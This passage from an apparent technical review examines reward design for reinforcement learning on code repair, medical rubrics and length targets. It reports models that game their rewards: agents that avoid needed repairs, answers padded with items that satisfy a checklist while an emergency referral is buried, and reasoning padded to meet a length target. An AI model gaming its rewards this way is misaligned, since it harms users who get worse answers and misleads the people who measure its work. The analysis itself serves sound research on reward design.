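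| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding the pass rate made little difference to pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where pass@1 was lower. It lowered pass@16 by about two points in every row. If two models have the same pass@1, the one with the lower pass@16 has its successes concentrated on fewer problems.

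These differences are small. In the first row, the main setting, only the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward could solve 15 of the test problems, and only the model trained on pass rates could solve 8 others. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that training on pass rates doesn't help than that it does harm.

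Rewarding the pass rate sped up learning at first in the main setting, but the advantage faded as training continued. The early gain was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by σ enlarges the differences between partly correct programs when few programs are fully correct.

They also tried two variations in the main setting. Giving harder tests more weight led to a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest led to 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

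Among the groups whose programs didn't all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, so a lack of variety in the scores doesn't explain these results. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates were pushing the model towards correct programs.

### Where the updates lead

The researchers took a copy of the model from early in the pass-rate run and chose problems on which all 16 of its programs failed. They got a correct program for each problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This left 392 problems.

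For each problem, they measured the probability that the smaller model would write that correct program, made one small GRPO update using only the 16 failed programs, and measured the probability again. An update towards a full solution should have raised the probability, but on most problems it barely changed. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, the probability rose noticeably under both rewards.

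They also tested the effect of updating on each failed program separately, using 20 randomly chosen problems. Within many groups, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out when GRPO added them together.

This test measured only one correct program per problem, so it could miss an update that made a different correct program more likely. The comparison with an added solution was also easy to pass, because that solution was a rewrite of the program whose probability the test measured. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single small update can't capture everything that happens over hundreds of them.

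To find out why the updates conflicted, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on rules of thumb that happened to fit the tests.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful failed programs. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), training made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

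When Li and colleagues varied the instructions and used a second judge, GPT-5.4, the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The 57.4% figure fell as low as 21.5%, and was 23.0% with GPT-5.4 and the original instructions.

The pass rate still contains useful information. In almost two-thirds of the problems with both kinds of failure, the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one. A conflict requires only one harmful program above the group's average and one helpful program below it, so it can easily occur among 16 programs even if the pass rate ranks most of them sensibly. A different algorithm may still lead to a correct solution, since many problems have more than one.

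### Giving harder tests more weight

Several training systems use the pass rate anyway. PRIME combines it with a learned reward for individual parts of the model's answer, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) adopts PRIME's programming problems and its pass-rate reward because the reward gives a denser signal. These systems show that training with the pass rate can work, but not that it works better than the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues point out that PRIME didn't study the pass rate in isolation.

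*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, describes a reward that changes how much each test is worth. The reward follows the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. The developers had several models attempt each problem and sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them. Under the strict version, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and all easier ones. The soft version divides each level's points equally among its tests.

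Suppose a problem has ten easy tests, four medium ones and two hard ones, and each level is worth a third of the points. A program that passes all the easy tests, three medium ones and one hard one has a pass rate of 0.875. It earns 0.75 under the soft version and 0.33 under the strict one. The strict version comes closer to counting completed stages, because a program can't make up for a missed medium test by passing a hard one.

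*MiMo* compares both versions with a baseline, but only briefly, as part of a larger training recipe. The weighted reward that Li and colleagues tested isn't a direct replication, because key details of *MiMo*'s method aren't public. Their reward gives credit for each test separately, as the soft version does, so their result provides little evidence about the strict version.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Binary*, 2026) found that the plain pass rate left fewer groups without a learning signal but could lead to worse final results than the all-or-nothing reward. They used Qwen3-8B and problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They attribute the worse results to the number of easy tests. A test counts as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it, and on 53% of the problems in one training collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A program can then beat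 the group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones.

Their method, VeRPO, recalculates each test's weight from the model's current attempts. If a share ρ of the programs pass a test, its weight is

w = exp(−αρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ)

The numerator gives hard tests more weight, and the denominator keeps a large cluster of similar tests from dominating. Suppose 90% of programs pass each of eighteen easy tests and 10% pass each of two hard ones. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives the easy tests nine times the total weight of the hard ones. With α = 2, VeRPO gives the hard tests about five times the total weight of the easy ones.

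VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing every test. Wang, Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 8.83 points in pass@1. Because the method changes both the weights and the final reward, we can't tell from the overall gain how much came from partial credit alone.

### Tests that pass before the work begins

Rewarding the pass rate can do much more harm when a model repairs existing software than when it solves competition problems. An empty answer to a competition problem passes almost no tests, but a large program with one bug may already pass nearly all of them, because most of the tests check that a repair doesn't break anything else.

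*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the original code passed 65 of 66 tests, so a model that left it alone would score 0.985. The agent's first edit omitted a necessary import, which reduced the score to 63/66, or 0.955. The completed repair passed all 66 tests but scored only 0.015 more than doing nothing, while the faulty first edit scored 0.030 less.

Across many repairs, the average loss for breaking something was 3.71 times the average gain for making progress. At that ratio, an edit that will either help or do damage is worth the risk only if it helps about 79% of the time. Changing the penalty rate can't correct this, because the rate multiplies gains and losses equally.

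Xu and colleagues used RLOO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to fix bugs. They stopped any run that scored below the untrained model for 30 updates in a row. The run that used pass rate as the reward met this condition at update 50. Near the end of that run, 58.3% of the positive training signal went to repairs that left the pass rate unchanged, which suggests that the model was learning to avoid risky edits.

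Weighting tests by difficulty didn't prevent the problem when the experimenters fixed the weights before training. That run also ended at update 50. The hardest tests counted only three times as much as the easiest, so even if the failing test in the example counted triple, untouched code would score 65/68, or 0.96.

A simpler change did prevent the collapse. If f is the share of passed tests for the requested change and p is the share of passed tests for existing features, the reward becomes their harmonic mean:

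2fp / (f + p)

A model that changes nothing has f = 0, so its reward is 0. The table compares this reward with several others after 200 updates. The scores are pass@1 percentages on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, and on 266 more complex problems from SWE-bench Pro.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| All-or-nothing | 34.63 | 16.54 |
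| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Version of VeRPO | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift, finished repairs only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift, with credit for intermediate versions | 38.30 | 20.16 |

CodeLift groups tests that exactly the same repairs pass, and groups repairs that pass the same tests. It weights each test group in proportion to the share of repair groups that fail it, so tests that every repair passes have no weight. As the model improves, the weights shift towards the tests it still fails.

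One problem came from pandas, a data-analysis library. The tests checked a new warning three times, once for each of three classes, but two other requirements once each. Repair A got the warning right and failed the other two requirements, while Repair B did the opposite.

| Requirement | Tests | CodeLift weight | Passed by A | Passed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 | 0.375 | 3 | 0 |
| Hidden class names | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
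| Block construction | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Other tests | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A has a higher pass rate than B, 7/9 to 6/9, only because someone wrote three tests for the warning. CodeLift gives B the higher score, 0.625 to 0.375, because B meets two of the three requirements.

CodeLift can also score the code each time the agent runs its own tests. In one attempt, the agent fixed a bug in NumPy and passed all eight tests, then rewrote the fix and broke five of them. A reward based only on the final code penalizes the whole attempt, while CodeLift reinforces the original fix and penalizes the rewrite. On SWE-bench Verified, scoring at each test run accounted for 2.47 points of CodeLift's 3.67-point lead over the all-or-nothing reward. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly all of the lead came from the test weights.

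Partial credit can therefore beat the all-or-nothing reward if the designer corrects what it measures. However, Xu and colleagues trained each of these versions of Qwen3 only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also had a reason to favour their own method. CodeLift did beat the all-or-nothing reward again with another model and training set, under both RLOO and GRPO.

### Problems the model never solves

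The all-or-nothing reward is useless if a model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a collection of programming problems that includes puzzles based on the 2010 game Manufactoria. Players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions before.

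In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept robots whose tape contained a particular sequence of colours. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Training with the all-or-nothing reward did not improve it. When the reward was the pass rate, the model improved somewhat but stalled after about 100 updates, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.

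Training worked when it rewarded the pass rate first and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each update used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce about three correct programs every four updates. The pass rate probably helped by making correct programs just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce.

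Li and colleagues gained nothing from a similar switch, probably because their models didn't need it. In their main setting, the model solved about 77% of the training problems at least once under either reward. The puzzles in DELTA also share a strategy, so learning to solve one helps with the others, whereas competition problems are more varied.

A pass-rate warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved any of them. The model could also learn to solve the original family by training on easier puzzles about matching colour patterns. Puzzles about treating colours as binary numbers didn't have the same effect, although they were about as difficult.

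### Poor measurement or cheating?

A repair agent that leaves a bug in place and scores 0.985 is gaming its reward in the broad sense, but it doesn't need to hide anything or make the work look finished. It stops when further effort is no longer worth the risk.

The 116 problems on which a harmful program scored best can't all be counted as cheating, because the harmful category includes slow programs and wrong algorithms as well as programs that fit only the tests. Li and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. A slow program that passes 84% of its tests can be an honest attempt. Xu and colleagues blocked some obvious ways to cheat by hiding the scoring tests, cutting off the internet and deleting the project history that might have contained the official fix. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would alter tests or write special cases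 for them if it could.

In three of the four comparisons by Li and colleagues, pass-rate training gave a pass@1 within 0.3 points of the result under the all-or-nothing reward. Pass@1 counts only fully correct programs, so it should have been lower if pass-rate training had taught models to settle for partial solutions to competition problems.

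## Adding up a checklist: easy items in place of the essential one

Tests can score a program, but nobody can run tests on medical advice or an essay. To train models on such tasks, designers often use a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second language model, the *judge*, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or unmet. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the reward as a weighted sum of these marks. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual version is

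reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Checklist scoring gives partial credit, measured against the total weight of all the criteria. Each missed criterion removes a fixed share of the reward, however well the answer does on the rest. Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should avoid.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a rubric for answering a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing the warning signs that call for urgent care has a weight of 10, only slightly more than the 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has already said.

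### Why the easy items win

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i, and let W be the total weight. The expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / W

Raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1 · wᵢ / W, whether the criterion is a hard diagnosis or a reminder to drink water. If the two have equal weights, the model gains as much from the reminder, which it can already write, as from the diagnosis. *Compensation* means making up for a missed essential part of a task by earning credit on easier parts.

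Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them is sending the patient to hospital. Answer A meets that criterion and four others, so it scores 0.5. Answer B doesn't send the patient to hospital but meets seven of the other criteria, so it scores 0.7. When GRPO compares the two, it makes B more likely and A less likely.

An answer that meets all ten criteria still scores highest. Replacing the essential item with easy ones raises the score only if something, such as limited medical knowledge, keeps the model from meeting the essential one reliably. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about the objective and does not prove that training will follow it.

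The designer could give the hospital criterion more weight. Any weight above 3 puts A ahead of B in this example, but the weight has to exceed 9 for the criterion to outweigh the other nine combined. In a rubric with thirty criteria, it would have to exceed 29.

The stated weights may also differ from the real ones when a judge returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, as some do. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence with such judges depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Equalizing these gaps made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction also enlarged the judge's errors on criteria with small gaps. However, Fan and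 colleagues define the right order by the number of criteria met, so B would rank above A in their test too.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward. It ran GRPO for 300 updates, with eight answers to each of 64 questions per update, and repeated the training three times.

The evaluation used two scores on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model never trained on these criteria. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

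Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. On the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the 4B training, saving copies of the model along the way, and found that most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

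The researchers also showed pairs of answers to two judges without any rubric. Among pairs with a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 65.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 93.6% of the time. The direction of the result therefore holds without the physicians' criteria, but its size varies widely between judges. When Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, scored the answers, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points.

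### Other possible causes

The trained model might have done worse because its answers were long, because it had drifted too far from the original model, or because the training questions were bad. The researchers tested these explanations while keeping the weighted sum.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
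| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, which is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the drop. It is weaker evidence that length has no effect, because these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Every GRPO run in the study whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters scored at least 48 for appropriateness.

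The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the critical ones would have given them about 38% of the positive weight, leaving most of it for the other criteria.

A *KL penalty* deducts reward as the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. A small penalty didn't help. A larger one restored most of the lost appropriateness but also removed most of the gain in coverage, so it worked mainly by limiting how much the model learned.

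To check the data, the researchers fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate a published set of answers that had scored well on similar rubrics. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about as high as with the repaired reward described below. Imitation was therefore the better method on these two medical measures, but it lowered scores on a medical exam and a science exam.

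The researchers also had GPT-5.6-luna score the answers, and it ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so a quirk of the evaluation judge is an unlikely cause. Errors by the training judge could still be a cause, because one model, Doubao-mini, gave every rubric reward in the study.

### Testing the reward before training

A designer can look for this problem without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them to resemble the trained model's behaviour, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

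Adding the name of a relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, since the checklist had no criterion against it. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase raised the reward by 1.1, so changes of about a point may be noise.

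If these effects add up, an answer that leaves out its key advice but mentions one more item can score 6.4 points higher. Leaving out the key advice loses few points partly because each criterion in a rubric of thirty equally weighted ones is worth only 3.3 points.

Adding correct material that the user hadn't asked for raised the score even more, by 22.7 points. This suggests the model could raise its score either by mentioning things briefly or by writing at length about side issues. The edit test can't show which one the model will learn in training, but it shows that neither is penalized.

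### Groups that count only when complete

The study's fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and the group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. *MiMo* used a similar rule in its strict scoring of programming tests.

To see what this changes, take a group of three equally weighted criteria. The model meets two easy ones with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.2. If the three outcomes are independent, the answer meets all of them with probability

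0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

The table shows how much the expected reward rises per unit of improvement in each probability, if this group is the whole rubric.

| Criterion | Current probability | Weighted sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Raising the hard criterion's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 now earns 0.081 instead of 0.033, while raising an easy one from 0.9 to 1 earns 0.018 instead of 0.033. In general, the gain from improving a criterion is the probability that all criteria in the group are met, divided by that criterion's own probability, so the same improvement always earns the most on the least reliable criterion.

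The drawback is that the reward becomes sparse when the model is bad at every item. If all three probabilities are 0.1, raising any one of them increases the expected reward by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per unit. The model completes the group once in a thousand answers, so the group acts as a small all-or-nothing reward.

Grouping can't penalize behaviour that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a needless test. Each group therefore also has a *failure clause*, which names a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For the car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups:

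| Group | Weight | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | Presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless causes |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaves out scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon |

A language model writes the groups once, before training. The judge reads each group as a paragraph and returns one verdict on it.

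An answer that missed the urgent warning signs lost 4% of the reward under the original rubric, whereas one that fails the emergency group loses 25%. But the rewards for the groups are still added together, so an answer that treats the accident as harmless could earn the other 75%.

### How well the repair worked

ProRubric raised coverage slightly above the weighted sum's level and recovered some of the lost appropriateness.

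| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

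The third row is the cleanest test of adding up the criteria, because it keeps their original wording and only requires all the criteria in a group to be met together. This change recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is less than the spread between ProRubric's own training runs.

Giving partial credit within each group did about as well as strict grouping, and so did asking the judge to read the whole original checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. The calculation with 0.81 and 0.18 therefore can't be the full explanation. In all three rewards, the judge never scores a criterion separately and adds it to the total.

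With a single group, the reward became sparse again, as predicted. In about two-thirds of the batches, every answer received the same reward, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

The results of the edit test also changed. Naming an extra item had raised the reward by 7.3 points. It now lowered the reward by 0.3 with the original criteria in groups and raised it by 2.2 under ProRubric. Adding a needless test now lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, possibly because many answers had already failed the relevant group and so had no credit left to lose there.

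ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 80%.

Language models produced all of these scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with HealthBench's set of physician judgements, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on criteria about the complexity of responses it scored 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. The study also used only single answers, although a real consultation often depends on follow-up questions.

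### Where the weighted sum did no harm

The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
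| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The medical rubrics were the easiest to satisfy by mentioning items. On science questions, where a criterion might require a derivation, 195 of 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness still fell, probably because the models added correct but unnecessary material. Grouping the original science criteria recovered only about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten criteria, so the wording mattered for science too.

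The writing rubrics also rewarded extra material, yet the models improved. The researchers don't have a confirmed explanation for this.

Some tasks do call for a long list. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research literature that rewards broad coverage, the weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric (62.9 to 61.1). Each relevant study in a literature review has some value without the others, but a medical answer that omits the emergency may be of little use even if the rest of it is correct.

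### Vetoes and prerequisites

A designer can also keep easy items from making up for an essential one by setting the reward for the whole answer to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images and label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. WebShop's product-type score has a similar effect.

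A veto closes the gap between groups that ProRubric leaves open, but it raises the risk of sparse rewards. Yu and colleagues report average scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. Their method also changed how the judge checked and scaled each criterion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the veto's effect.

Other designs apply the veto more narrowly. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer violates a criterion added to prevent gaming, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels credit when the judge confirms a listed pitfall. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for explaining a treatment could depend on having the right diagnosis. This needs more preparation than ProRubric because a person or model has to identify the dependencies.

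*MetaRubric* (2026) still adds up the criteria but adjusts their weights during training. Types of criteria that the model keeps missing gain weight, and a limit on the adjustment prevents optional criteria from outweighing required ones of the same type. Hard criteria then count for more, but none is a veto, so an answer can still make up for missing one by meeting others.

### What the checklist leaves out

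*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already found that rubric training could improve scores while making answers worse. It stresses two other causes: mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the results. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

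The most common mistake, in 32.9% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. This matters for ProRubric because its judge must confirm that many requirements are all met. A judge that overlooks missing parts would make the strict group lenient again.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with it, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

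Mahmoud and colleagues point to how the rubrics are weighted. Criteria that require something to be present had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalizing criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. But this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, because they didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric. They also trained only once per setting.

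### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to using the same rubric throughout training. If a tidy summary always satisfies the criterion "well organized", every training step reinforces writing one, whatever it contains. The paper proposes ignoring a random part of each rubric at each step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

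A weaker judge scored the Qwen3 models during training, and a stronger one checked them every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72. The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
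|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a medical score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored even lower, at 27.0.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The best medical score at any point in training was 31.5 with half the criteria dropped and 31.2 with none dropped, so a designer able to use the stronger judge might do nearly as well by stopping training at the peak. Nearly all the results come from single training runs.

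Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One rubric about an elbow injury in children had three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after age five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the 8B model's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

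Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change the relative value of easy and hard ones. If a share f of them is dropped at each step, each answer's average advantage, before GRPO's rescaling, is 1 − f times what it was. An easy reminder still counts as much on average as an equally weighted diagnosis. Dropping adds noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts. An essential criterion is as likely to be dropped as a trivial one unless the designer protects it.

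In their experiment, the stronger judge scored answers on detailed rubrics, which measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. Dropout may therefore make a weak judge harder to exploit while still letting easy items make up for the essential one.

### How far the explanations compete

The grouping experiments show that adding up the criteria causes part of the harm, because the same criteria did less damage when the judge scored them together. But most of the loss in appropriateness remained, and the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain some of it.

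An additional test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports both explanations. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as it had risen from grouping the original criteria, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Filling a gap in the rubrics and changing how the criteria combine each helped, and doing both helped more. However, the new criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measure, so some improvement was to be expected.

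The buried emergency referral also fits the second explanation better than the first. An answer that mentions 911 after 2,165 characters can still satisfy a criterion that requires a referral. Such an answer has added material that the rubric never penalized, but it hasn't necessarily made up for a missed item. ProRubric's failure clauses are partly meant to fill such gaps in the rubric, so the version with the original wording gives the clearer evidence about compensation.

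The training judge may account for some of the rest. Before training with the weighted sum, Doubao-lite accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. The grouping experiments kept the training judge fixed, while Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge and kept the weighted sum, so neither study shows how much of the benefit of grouping would remain with a more accurate judge.

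## Numeric targets: penalties on the length of an answer

A program can count an answer's length exactly, which avoids the risk of a judge misreading the answer. Designers usually count *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. If a designer asks for 1,000 tokens and the model writes 700, the shortfall is 300. A model can still game this target, because length is only a proxy for what the designer wants, such as careful reasoning, a low computing bill or a summary that fits the page.

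Length matters most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. More working usually helps on hard problems, but every token takes computing time.

### A price per token

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to work to a requested length. They added an instruction to each maths problem to think for T tokens, with T drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For an answer of n tokens, the reward was

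reward = C − α · |T − n|

where C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This penalty is two-sided, since it charges for excess as well as shortfall. With α = 0.0003, an answer that is 1,000 tokens off loses 0.3. A correct answer more than about 3,333 tokens off scores below a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Training capped the context at about 4,000 tokens, so this could happen only when the target was near one end of the range.

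Smaller misses matter more in practice. Writing another 100 tokens past the target lowers the score by 0.03, so the model benefits only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. If the answer is still short of the target, another 100 tokens raise the score by 0.03 even when they do nothing to help solve the problem. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a model that can solve a problem in 400 scores 0.52 if it stops there and 1 if it pads its answer to 2,000.

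A designer who only wants to limit cost can charge for excess alone, which is a shortfall penalty turned upside down. Aggarwal and Welleck instead multiplied by correctness in their second version, L1-Max:

reward = C · clip(α · (T − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. The table compares the three forms for a target of 2,000 tokens, using a rate of 0.0003 for each. The paper doesn't give the rate for L1-Max.

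| Answer | Two-sided | Excess only | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under L1-Max, a correct answer never scores below a wrong one, but L1-Max also rewards the model for using fewer tokens than the target. Suppose the model can write 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, and both lengths are within the limit. The excess-only penalty gives the longer answer a higher expected reward, 0.9 against 0.8, while L1-Max gives the shorter one more, 0.64 against 0.45.

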